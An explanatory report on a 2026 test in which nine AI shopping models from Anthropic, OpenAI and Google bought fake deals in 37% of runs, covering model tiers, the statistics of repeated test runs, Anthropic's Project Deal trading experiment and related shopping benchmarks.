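# How nine AI models differed in the No Hacks fake-deal shopping test

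## AI shopping agents, model families and fake deals

An AI shopping agent is an AI model that chooses or buys products on a person's behalf. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write, answer questions and operate other software. By late 2025, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, all offered shoppers some version of one. Shoppers who use an agent rely on it to notice bad offers, which agents often miss. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 6,156 Christmas shopping attempts, and the models bought an obviously false bargain in 37% of them. Some models failed far more often than others, which raises the question of whether how well a model shops depends on its size or its vendor (the company that makes it).

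### How a shopping agent works

A shopping task begins with a request, usually for a product that meets a few conditions. The security company F-Secure built its own agent and asked it for a spring coat, telling it to check the details and reviews, get the best deal and do everything automatically. The request defined the best deal as the cheapest coat with good reviews. Many shoppers would leave out that definition, and the model would then have to decide whether "best deal" means the lowest price, the best value or the largest discount, the only one of the three measures by which a fake deal comes out ahead.

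Next the agent reads the listings. It may get the text and code of the web page, a screenshot, or structured data, which is a list of labelled fields such as name, price and rating. In ACES, the mock shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an agent can browse a visual page or work from a ranked list in JSON, a common format for structured data. ABxLab, a test system from the MIT Media Lab, instead rewrites the code of an existing shop's pages before the agent sees them. Retailers have also begun to adapt, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft released tools in 2025 to help them convert their sites into a form agents can handle more easily.

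A fake deal can be more prominent in a screenshot of a listing than in structured data. The screenshot may show an old price crossed out in red with a countdown beside it. In structured data, the old price may be one number among twenty, or the shop may have left it out.

The model then compares the listings with the request, without following a fixed formula. It may write out some reasoning first, but it doesn't have to calculate the size of a discount or check whether the old price was real. The outcome also varies between attempts at the same task, as F-Secure found with its coat, so testers repeat each task many times and count the results. Each complete attempt by one model at one task is called a run.

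A shopping agent finishes by either recommending a product or buying it. According to Fortune, many shopping chatbots in late 2025 still did little more than fetch product listings and link to the retailer's site, where the user could check the offer again before paying. Other agents fill the cart themselves. In *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*, a trial by the website analytics company Crazy Egg, agents made at least seven decisions about what to put in the cart without asking the user to confirm. If one of those items is a fake deal, the mistake costs the user money unless something else stops the order.

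### Models and finished products

That "something else" is the difference between a bare model and a finished product. Developers reach a bare model through a programming interface, and it works only with the instructions, listings and tools they supply. A product such as the ChatGPT app combines a model with a search engine or product catalogue, filters that remove some sellers, a checkout, and payment checks.

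Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* gives an idea of how much the tools and data sources around a model vary. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's Instant Checkout. Microsoft Copilot ran a derivative of GPT-5.1 and drew on Bing's Shopping Graph, a product database. These two assistants had closely related models but quite different sources of listings. Google's Gemini also had a Shopping Graph, while Perplexity searched the live web and had its own checkout. For Anthropic's Claude, Smarter Sorting named only the model, Opus 4.5.

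A shopping app may pick false bargains more or less often than the bare model whose name it carries, because each added part can change the result in either direction. A filter might discard a dubious seller before the model reads the listing, and a payment check might block an order the model has already placed. But a catalogue can give the model outdated prices. Crazy Egg says that keeping thousands of listings in sync across many merchants is far harder than the companies had expected.

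Product names also don't show which model is running. On a price list for business customers, OpenAI identifies the chat model "GPT-6 Pro" as GPT-6 Astra and plain "GPT-6" as GPT-6 Sol, the middle of the GPT-6 range.

### How vendors sell models in tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell several models, from small and cheap to large and expensive. A model's place in that range is its tier. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input).

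Anthropic's public range in November 2026 had four tiers. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long projects, Claude Opus 5.5 for most workloads, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a balance of speed and intelligence, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting data. Claude Mythos 5.2 shares Fable's tier because, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, the two are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

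Opus therefore sits below Fable and Mythos, so a result for Claude Opus is not one for Anthropic's strongest model. Readers can easily confuse the two because Opus used to be Anthropic's top model. Opus 4.5 still counted as the frontier model in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded goods for the company's staff.

OpenAI's range had three steps. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the model for a customer's hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Below them was GPT-6 Luna, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described as the lower tier at its launch in September. With Luna's launch price from Franzen and the GPT-6.2 prices from Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the two companies' ranges line up almost exactly:

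| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| $4 / $20 | Claude Opus 5.5 | no GPT-6 model |
| $2 / $10 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (starting price) | GPT-6 Luna |

The top models cost 80 times as much per token as the bottom ones. No OpenAI model matches Opus on price, so comparing the second-best model from each company would pair Opus with a model that costs half as much per token.

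Google's range is harder to put in order. Google Cloud's *Google models* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon, Neon and Hydrogen, and describes Carbon and Argon in identical words, as the frontier model for deep work on complex tasks. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) places Hydrogen below both and gives its price as $1.50 per million tokens. Neon followed on 18 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Google Cloud also still lists several older, cheaper models named Flash and Flash-Lite, so "a small Google model" could mean Hydrogen or any of half a dozen others.

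All three vendors released new models between 9 and 18 November, so identifying a model tested that month requires its version number as well as a family name such as "Opus" or "Gemini".

### Why tier is only a stand-in for size

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Vendors rarely publish that number. Project Deal describes Haiku as Anthropic's smallest model, and Anthropic's *Claude models explained* refers to Fable as larger than Opus. Neither gives a figure, so nobody outside the company can say how much larger Opus is than Haiku. For most other models, outsiders have only the price and the vendor's description to judge size by.

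Price is a weak guide to a model's size because it also changes for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 for input and $75 for output on Anthropic's price list, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. The newer model may be smaller, or Anthropic may run it more efficiently or accept a thinner margin. OpenAI halved the price of Sol in September, and Sol's test scores went up at the same time. The company told Franzen that better inference (the running of a finished model) and caching had made the cut possible.

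Training also differs between tiers and versions. Newer models are often trained with newer data and methods, and a newer model from a lower tier can outperform an older one from a higher tier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 was cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5 and better at many tasks. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. On another evaluation, Sol beat the previous Astra.

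Then there is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from low to max. The effect can be larger than the gap between tiers. Willison asked the GPT-6.2 models for the same drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, at several levels and recorded the cost:

| Effort level | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
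| high | 11.55 cents | 2.41 cents |
| xhigh | 17.70 cents | 6.74 cents |
| max | 88.71 cents | 13.69 cents |

Sol at its highest setting cost more than Astra at "high". These are single drawings, which are little evidence of quality, but they show why effort settings matter when comparing models. If a tester runs a large model at high effort and a small one at low effort, the result alone can't show how much of the gap comes from size and how much from effort.

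Anthropic says that its model classes do not specialise in kinds of work and differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle. If so, a small model should fall behind mostly on difficult tasks. Spotting an obviously false bargain does not seem difficult, at least for a person, so a wide gap between classes would be somewhat surprising.

### How a false bargain works

In the No Hacks test, the fake deal is the offer that Manic counted as an obviously false bargain. Shops used such offers on people long before AI agents began shopping. F-Secure describes a typical example, in which an online boutique advertised a green sweater with sheep on it for $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% off" retirement sale with only six left in stock. F-Secure reports that when a researcher asked ChatGPT about the sweater, it repeated the price, the discount and the stock count, but also mentioned some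 negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card.

The $199 is the reference price, the "was" or list price shown beside a lower selling price. Shoppers use it to judge the offer. Few people know what a sheep sweater should cost, so $59.99 next to $199 looks like a saving of $139.01. If similar sweaters sell for $60 elsewhere, the shopper saves almost nothing, but can only find that out by checking other sellers.

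A 70% discount is large enough to make the shopper want the offer to be real. It is also the best clue that something is wrong, because shops seldom cut a price that customers were really paying by more than two-thirds. The retirement sale provides an excuse for such a large discount.

The claim that only six sweaters remain creates urgency, which discourages the shopper from checking. A deadline has the same effect. Good Morning America reported on a buyer named Svehla, who saw an advertisement from a supposed cap maker of 53 years whose workshop was closing "next Wednesday". Svehla bought a cap and added a tip. The "handmade" goods shipped from mainland China and were disappointing in quality.

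The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set the country's official standard for reference prices in its *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967), which remain in force as part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the guides, a former price is genuine if the seller offered the article to the public at that price "on a regular basis for a reasonably substantial period of time". It is fictitious if, for example, the seller set an inflated price only to cut it later. If sellers compare their price with what other shops charge, the higher figure "must be based upon fact". The guides are not themselves law. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, they indicate how the FTC will judge a price claim under the statute it enforces, and state courts may also consult them.

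A false bargain may come from a real retailer who delivers exactly what the buyer ordered and lies only about the saving. A fake shop, the subject of CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), may send nothing or exist to collect card numbers. An agent has to identify the seller to detect a fake shop, but it needs the product's price history or other sellers' prices to detect a false reference price. A finished shopping product may have those price records, but a model given only the listing can judge only whether the saving is plausible and whether the seller is pressuring the buyer too hard.

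## The No Hacks test and how the nine models ranked

Slobodan Manic published the test on 25 November 2026 in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers. Across nine models and 6,156 runs, Manic found a fake-deal rate of 37%, and only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. The article's summary doesn't give individual rates for the other eight models, so it doesn't show how they ranked behind Opus. The 60% reported for Claude Haiku isn't in the summary either and is unconfirmed.

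### What the totals reveal about the other models

The models bought the fake deal in 37% of the 6,156 runs, or about 2,280. The number of runs divides exactly by nine, so each model may have had 684, although the summary doesn't confirm this. If so, the eight models other than Opus would average a fake-deal rate of about 42%. If Haiku's rate really was 60%, the remaining seven would average about 39%, though any one of them could be far above or below that.

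Opus avoided the fake deal, but its result doesn't show how Anthropic's other models compared with those from OpenAI and Google. The summary doesn't show whether Manic tested Claude Fable, the tier above Opus. If Fable was among the nine, it bought the fake deal at least once, which means a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same company.

### Details of the design

The summary describes the task only as Christmas shopping. Readers need the full article for the exact model versions, reasoning effort, instruction, products and test conditions, and for the models' reasons and Manic's interpretation. Several of these details could change what the 37% means.

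"Claude Opus" could mean Opus 5.5 or a version as old as Opus 4.1. A perfect score for Opus 5.5 would help someone choosing an agent now, while the same score for an older version would suggest that some earlier models could already avoid this kind of offer.

Buying the fake deal would also be a clearer mistake if the model was asked for a good present within a budget than if it was asked for the biggest discount.

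Manic describes the offer as "obviously fake." That is fair if the listing itself showed the offer was fake, for example with an absurd reference price, but less fair if the models would have needed price records to check it.

"Bought" could mean that an agent completed a checkout in a mock shop or only named the product it would buy. Without a checkout, the test can't show whether the agent would stop before paying.

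### Manic and No Hacks

Manic is a website consultant with more than 15 years of experience, according to Search Engine Journal's author profile, *Slobodan Manic*. Manic founded No Hacks, which publishes articles, a newsletter and a weekly podcast about how AI agents use the web. The podcast's episode list, *No Hacks with Slobodan Manic*, includes earlier hands-on tests, one of them on three Shopify stores.

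No Hacks takes no sponsorship. Advisory and audit work pays for it, as Manic explains in *Five Years of No Hacks*, an episode from earlier in 2026. The episode notes advertise a website audit based on *Machine-First Architecture*, Manic's method, which covers how machines read a website and complete transactions on it. Manic therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, since surprising results about shopping agents could persuade companies to pay for advice. That interest gives no obvious reason to favour any of the three AI vendors.

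Eight of the nine models bought the fake deal at least once. This also seems to conflict with Manic's statement in the anniversary episode that "AI is too smart for any stupid hack" of the kind marketers had used for two decades, since a false discount is arguably one of those hacks.

In the same episode, Manic criticised companies that ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times and average their position in its answers, objecting that the answers vary with the user's location and what the assistant has learned about that user. A controlled shopping test can avoid much of this problem by giving every model the same task. But the objection still applies to treating 37% as the chance that a particular shopper's assistant will pick a fake deal.

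## How much the No Hacks numbers can show

The precision of each model's No Hacks result depends on how Manic divided the 6,156 runs among models and tasks, but the published summary gives only the total. If we again assume that each model had 684 runs, all with the fake deal on offer, and that Haiku's rate was 60%, the other seven models averaged 39%. Seven identical rates would give that average, but so would three rates of 80% and four of about 8%.

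### Margins of error for independent runs

A model's rate over 684 runs is an estimate of its true rate, the one it would show over an endless series of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for the uncertainty. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. In about 95% of tests, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. Haiku's observed rate was 60%, so its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 684), or 1.9 percentage points. The margin of error is about ±4 points, which puts Haiku's true rate probably between 56% and 64%.

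The standard error formula doesn't work for Opus, which bought no fake deals in 684 runs. With an observed rate of 0, the formula gives a standard error of 0, which would wrongly imply that Opus could never buy one. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a model's true rate is p, its chance of avoiding the fake deal n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is used as a 95% upper limit. For Opus the limit is 3/684, or about 0.4%, which is one fake deal in 228 runs.

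The estimates wouldn't change much if the runs weren't split equally among the models. With half as many runs each, Haiku's margin of error would be ±5 points and Opus's upper limit would be 0.9%. The test was therefore too large for Opus's result to be put down to luck on a handful of attempts.

Models close to the average are harder to rank. The difference between two models near 39% has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so scores of 38% and 41% wouldn't show which model was better.

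### Repeated runs of the same task

All these margins are valid only if the runs are independent, meaning that one run's result gives no hint about another's. Repeated shopping runs seldom meet that condition. For example, an agent might have to choose a scarf for someone's grandmother from the same page 57 times. It may buy the fake deal nearly every time if it's on a plain wool scarf, but never if it's on a football scarf, whatever the price. In either case, the runs after the first few add little information.

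*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reviews the statistical advice on this problem. It cites Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate evidence, and Miller's recommendation that testers of AI models calculate the standard error from each question's average score rather than from all the answers pooled together.

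The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure how much repeating tasks reduces the information from each run. In this formula, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 0 if the task makes no difference, and 1 if a model always does the same thing on a given task but not the same thing on every task. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective runs, the number of independent runs that would give the same information.

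The No Hacks summary doesn't give the number of tasks, so take an invented design in which each model attempts 12 tasks 57 times each, with a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 56 × 0.3 = 17.8, and 684 / 17.8 leaves about 38 effective runs. Haiku's margin grows from ±4 points to about ±16, and Opus's upper limit rises from 0.4% to about 8%. Other values of ρ give these results for the same 12 tasks:

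| ρ | Effective runs | Margin on Haiku's 60% | Upper limit for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 684 | ±4 points | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 104 | ±9 points | 3% |
| 0.3 | 38 | ±16 points | 8% |
| 0.5 | 24 | ±20 points | 13% |
| 0.8 | 15 | ±25 points | 20% |

Opus's own results can't show which row applies because they are all zeros, with no variation to divide between tasks and runs. A tester would have to use a value of ρ estimated from other models.

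Measurements from other kinds of test suggest that 0.3 is a low guess. Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com ran two AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774. GPT-5 had a higher correlation than the older GPT-4o at all three levels of difficulty, so newer models may repeat their results more. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a set of coding tasks. Neither study involved shopping, where ρ could be lower, especially if the tasks were very similar. But if ρ were low because the tasks were nearly identical, the narrow margin would apply only to tasks of that kind.

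However many times a tester repeats a task, the effective runs for that task never exceed 1/ρ. With 12 tasks and a ρ of 0.3, the limit is 40 effective runs in total. Ten runs per task would already provide 32, and the other 47 runs per task add only six more. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The correlation had no apparent relation to a model's size or family, so there is no reason to exempt larger models from the correction.

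A model can word its answers differently from run to run and still make the same choice. Search Engine Land, another trade publication, reported on a study in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The odds of getting the same list of recommendations twice were under 1 in 100. Two different lists could still include the same favourite, and the fake-deal rate depends only on whether the model chooses one particular offer.

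The test settings also affect ρ. One of them, temperature, controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Even at zero, where chance should play no part, some variation remains. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one model at zero temperature produced 80 different texts. Most of the runs still produced the same text as another run.

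Adding tasks reduces uncertainty far more than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, assuming that tasks differ from each other much more than repeated runs of one task do. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10. If each model in the invented No Hacks design had attempted 171 tasks four times each, the same 684 runs would have given as much information as 360 independent ones. Haiku's margin would be ±5 points and Opus's upper limit 0.8%.

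With only 12 tasks, even ±16 points is probably too narrow. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, tasks). With fewer, the standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty.

Even with these limits, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between Haiku and Opus. In the 12-task design, each task accounts for at most a twelfth of Haiku's runs, so a rate of 60% means that Haiku bought the fake deal at least once on at least eight tasks, while Opus never bought it. If the two models were equally likely to fall for fake deals, each of those eight tasks would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of all eight favoring the same one would be 1 in 128.

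Comparing two models task by task is also fairer than comparing their overall rates, because both face the same easy and hard listings. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend such paired tests. Without pairing, the margin of error on the difference between two mid-table models would be about ±22 points, wide enough that much of the order among the other seven could be due to chance.

No correction of this kind would help if the whole test used one page of products. In an earlier test by the same author, *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models picked from the same 20 products 1,980 times. A fake-deal test with that design would measure precisely how each model responds to one offer but give little idea of how it responds to others.

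### The chance rate

The No Hacks summary doesn't say how many products the models chose from, so it's unclear whether 37% is above chance. A model picking at random from k products would choose the fake deal in 1/k of its runs. With two products, the chance rate is 50%, and the nine models would have chosen the fake deal less often than chance. With four, it is 25%, and 37% would suggest a moderate attraction to the fake deal. With 20, as in the Shopify test, it is 5%, and the models would have picked the fake deal more than seven times as often as chance. Haiku's 60% would be above chance with any choice of two or more products, although by only ten points with two.

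A model that repeats its choices can get a perfect score by chance. Suppose a model picked one product at random for each of 12 tasks and made the same choice in all 57 repeats. With four products per task, it would avoid the fake deal on every task about 3% of the time. With 20 products, it would do so 54% of the time, finishing with zero fake deals in 684 runs without using the prices at all. Real models don't choose this way, but the example shows why a perfect score over 684 runs can be weaker evidence than it seems.

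The figure of 1/k also assumes that a model's choices don't depend on where products appear in the list. Didenko and colleagues cite measurements by Zheng and others on 1,000 multiple-choice questions for which models should have chosen each of the four answers equally often. LLaMA-30B, an older model, chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time. If shopping agents have similar biases, a fake deal that always comes first will attract some models and not others because of its position rather than its discount. Testers can remove most of this effect by moving each product through every position in turn.

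Models also differ in which products they tend to pick. Even the three Claude models in the Shopify test never agreed on the top product, although they saw the same 20 items. Suppose the fake deal in the Christmas test was on a product that Haiku usually picks and Opus usually passes over. Their rates would differ even if the price affected neither model's choice. Testers could check for this by offering the same product at an ordinary price, with no discount, and subtracting the rate at which each model picks it from that model's fake-deal rate.

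### Genuine deals of equal depth

A low fake-deal rate could mean that a model recognises false bargains, or that it stays away from discounts altogether. To tell which, a tester needs to offer a genuine deal of equal depth: the same product with the same percentage off, but with a real former price. Here are two invented models, each choosing among four similar products:

| How often the model picks the product | Model A | Model B |
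|---|---|---|
| At an ordinary price | 25% | 25% |
| With a genuine 70% discount | 0% | 70% |
| With a fake 70% discount | 0% | 0% |

Models A and B would both match Opus's perfect score in a test that offered only fake deals, but only Model B distinguishes fake deals from genuine ones. Model A rejects every listing with a crossed-out price, so a shopper who used it would also miss every real bargain. The difference between the genuine-deal rate and the fake-deal rate is 0 points for Model A and 70 for Model B. This difference measures detection better than the fake-deal rate alone.

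The same comparison would help explain a high rate. If Haiku also bought genuine deals 60% of the time, it would be treating both kinds of discount alike. A rate of 95% for genuine deals would mean it was detecting some fake deals and missing others.

Comparing purchases of a genuine deal and a fake one works only if the listing contains a clue that the discount is false. Without a clue, even a careful human shopper would buy both equally often. The No Hacks summary mentions no genuine deal, so Opus's zero is consistent with either invented model.

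### Size, training and reasoning effort

Even if a better-controlled test confirmed that Opus detects fake deals and Haiku doesn't, it wouldn't show why. The reason could be size, but the two models may also differ in their training data and methods, in how recently Anthropic made them, and in how much they reason before choosing. Statisticians call possible causes that change together confounded. More runs of the same two models would measure the gap more precisely but couldn't separate these causes.

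Reasoning effort is the easiest of these causes to isolate. Suppose a tester ran Opus at high effort and Haiku at low effort, and Haiku bought the fake deal 60% of the time. If Haiku's rate dropped to 10% at high effort, most of the gap would have come from a setting the user can change. If it stayed near 60%, effort would not explain the gap.

The nine models may have been a small, a medium and a large one from each of three vendors, although the summary doesn't confirm this. Each vendor's result would then rest on three models, however many times each was tested. If Anthropic's three had the lowest average, the reason could be something about how the company trains all its models, or Opus alone could have pulled the average down. Swapping one model for a newer version might change the order of the vendors. Didenko and colleagues warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, statistical tests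 designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time can give one 8% to 12% of the time, and the No Hacks test had only nine models.

A consistent pattern across all three vendors would be stronger evidence. If tier made no difference, the large model would still beat the small one at all three vendors one time in eight. The models would rank in exact tier order at all three, with the large model best and the small one worst, only one time in 216. That result would be good evidence that a higher tier helps. It wouldn't show that size was the reason, because vendors may also train their expensive models differently.

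Anthropic removed some of the confounding in Project Deal by varying whether Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 represented each participant. Both models came from the same vendor and carried the same version number, so neither the company nor the generation could easily explain a difference in results. But Anthropic used only one model from each tier, and the effect of size could not be separated from the effect of any difference in training.

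Testing successive versions of Haiku would show how much a newer generation helps within one tier, although the vendor may change a model's size between versions without announcing it. Size is the hardest cause to isolate, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model at half its size while keeping everything else the same. They could come closest to isolating it by testing a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the developer had published their sizes and trained them all the same way.

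## Large and small models from the same company

In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's staff, and people represented by the larger of two Claude models got better prices. Two shopping benchmarks from 2026 also show wide gaps between OpenAI models. None of the three includes a result for fake deals, so they only indirectly help explain why Opus never bought one while Haiku reportedly did in 60% of runs.

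### How Project Deal worked

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone. The employees honored the 186 deals from one run, worth just over $4,000 in total, by bringing in the goods and exchanging them.

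Anthropic ran the same market four times. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the runs, including the one whose deals counted. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the assignment was random, Haiku users were not systematically more likely to have worse goods or odder instructions than Opus users. No run used Haiku alone, so the experiment can't show how a market of small models would work.

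The same people took part in both mixed runs, so Anthropic could compare each person's results under Opus with their results under Haiku. Only people who switched models between runs contribute much to that comparison. With equal odds of getting either model in each run, about half of the 69 people should have switched, so the estimate of extra deals depends on roughly 35 people.

### Deals and prices

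Anthropic published its estimates with p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. The approximate 95% ranges below are calculated from those estimates and p-values.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.8 to 3.3 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.2 lower to 13.5 higher | 0.057 |
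| Selling price, mixed runs only | $3.64 more | $0.90 to $6.40 more | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all four runs | $2.68 more | $0.30 to $5.10 more | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four runs | $2.45 less | $0.50 to $4.40 less | 0.015 |

Two extra deals is a large difference, since 186 two-person deals among 69 people works out to about 5.4 per person. But some of those extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made, since a Haiku agent can't buy the only bicycle if an Opus agent has already bought it. The gap between the models in a shared market could therefore be wider than the gain from moving everyone to Opus.

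An agent can make more deals without making better choices. In the all-Opus run that counted, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had.

The $3.64 figure comes from 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model. Anthropic's examples show much larger gaps than the average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid it up, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

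The estimates use 782 deals from all four runs and adjust for which item was sold. Opus's advantage of about $2.50, whether buying or selling, is 12% or 13% of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic randomised the models but not the deals, and it warns that the figures may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. In that case, part of the advantage would come from skill at searching rather than bargaining.

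Opus sellers got a simple average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. Those averages cover different goods, and the adjusted estimate of the difference between the two buyer models is less than half as large.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778). Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker for buyers, because the range of uncertainty includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

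### Whether people noticed

Participants rated their deals before Anthropic revealed which models had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.378).

The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking alone can't establish that, because with only 28 people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. That range is consistent with either no preference or a moderate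 one. The fairness ratings support the conclusion better.

A buyer would struggle to notice a loss of $2.45 without seeing the price another agent would have got. A fake deal is even harder to notice, because the crossed-out price makes it look as if the buyer saved money. If small models do fall for such offers more often, their users may never complain.

### Three Claude models and 20 Shopify products

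In the Shopify test, which Manic published on 2 November 2026, each of the three Claude models had a different favourite among the 20 products. The article's summary doesn't name the favourites or explain the choices, so readers can't tell from it whether the largest model chose better than the other two.

If one of the 20 products was clearly the best, at least two of the three models had the wrong favourite. If several were equally good, the models may have had different favourites without any being wrong. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of either, because three favourites drawn at random from 20 products would all differ about 86% of the time. To find out whether a larger model chooses better, a tester has to decide in advance which product best meets the request.

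Models from the same vendor evidently don't always choose the same products, and agents from different vendors often agree. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* describes a November 2026 study in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company gave four finished agents 1,270 prompts. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73% of the time, and all four had the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases. The study isn't directly comparable to the No Hacks test, because the finished agents did their own searching and could all choose a famous brand.

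### OpenAI and Google models on shopping tasks

A benchmark with correct answers can show whether one model's choices are better than another's or only different. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave seven models 662 shopping tasks, each based on real Amazon products. The model saw only some of the shopper's requirements at first. It had to find the rest in the shopper's profile or by asking questions, and then recommend one product. A recommendation counted as correct if it was the intended product or met every requirement.

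Two of the models were GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 mini, both at medium reasoning effort:

| Average per task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 39.6% | 31.6% |
| Searches | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Checks of product details | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Review look-ups | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Questions to the shopper | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. Each model attempted every task once, so this test avoids the problem of repeated runs on a few tasks. The smaller model asked slightly more questions but did much less checking before making a recommendation. Checking less may explain some of its errors, although Du and colleagues didn't test whether making it check more would help.

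A newer version made about as much difference as a higher tier. GPT-5.4, also at medium effort, got 47.0% right, 7 percentage points more than GPT-5.

The widest gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, 16 points, was on tasks about ratings and numbers of reviews, which were among the easiest for the seven models as a group. That doesn't fit the idea that small models fall behind mainly on hard problems, though the idea does fit the gap of only one point on tasks that stated the product's features outright.

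*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as buyers and merchants in a simulated market. Three came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range: Sol, Terra and Luna. The names (sun, earth, moon) suggest descending size, and Luna was also the lower tier of the later GPT-6 range, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes. The main set had 200 tasks, and another 60 used a catalogue of 785,022 listings. A program rather than an AI judge checked the results.

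| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer score, main tasks | 86.1% | 78.3% | 59.0% |
| Merchant score, main tasks | 84.9% | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| Buyer score, large catalogue | 86.2% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Main tasks without full credit | 63 | 78 | 105 |
| Mostly because of poor evidence | 28 | 29 | 27 |
| Mostly because of a poor choice | 8 | 14 | 23 |

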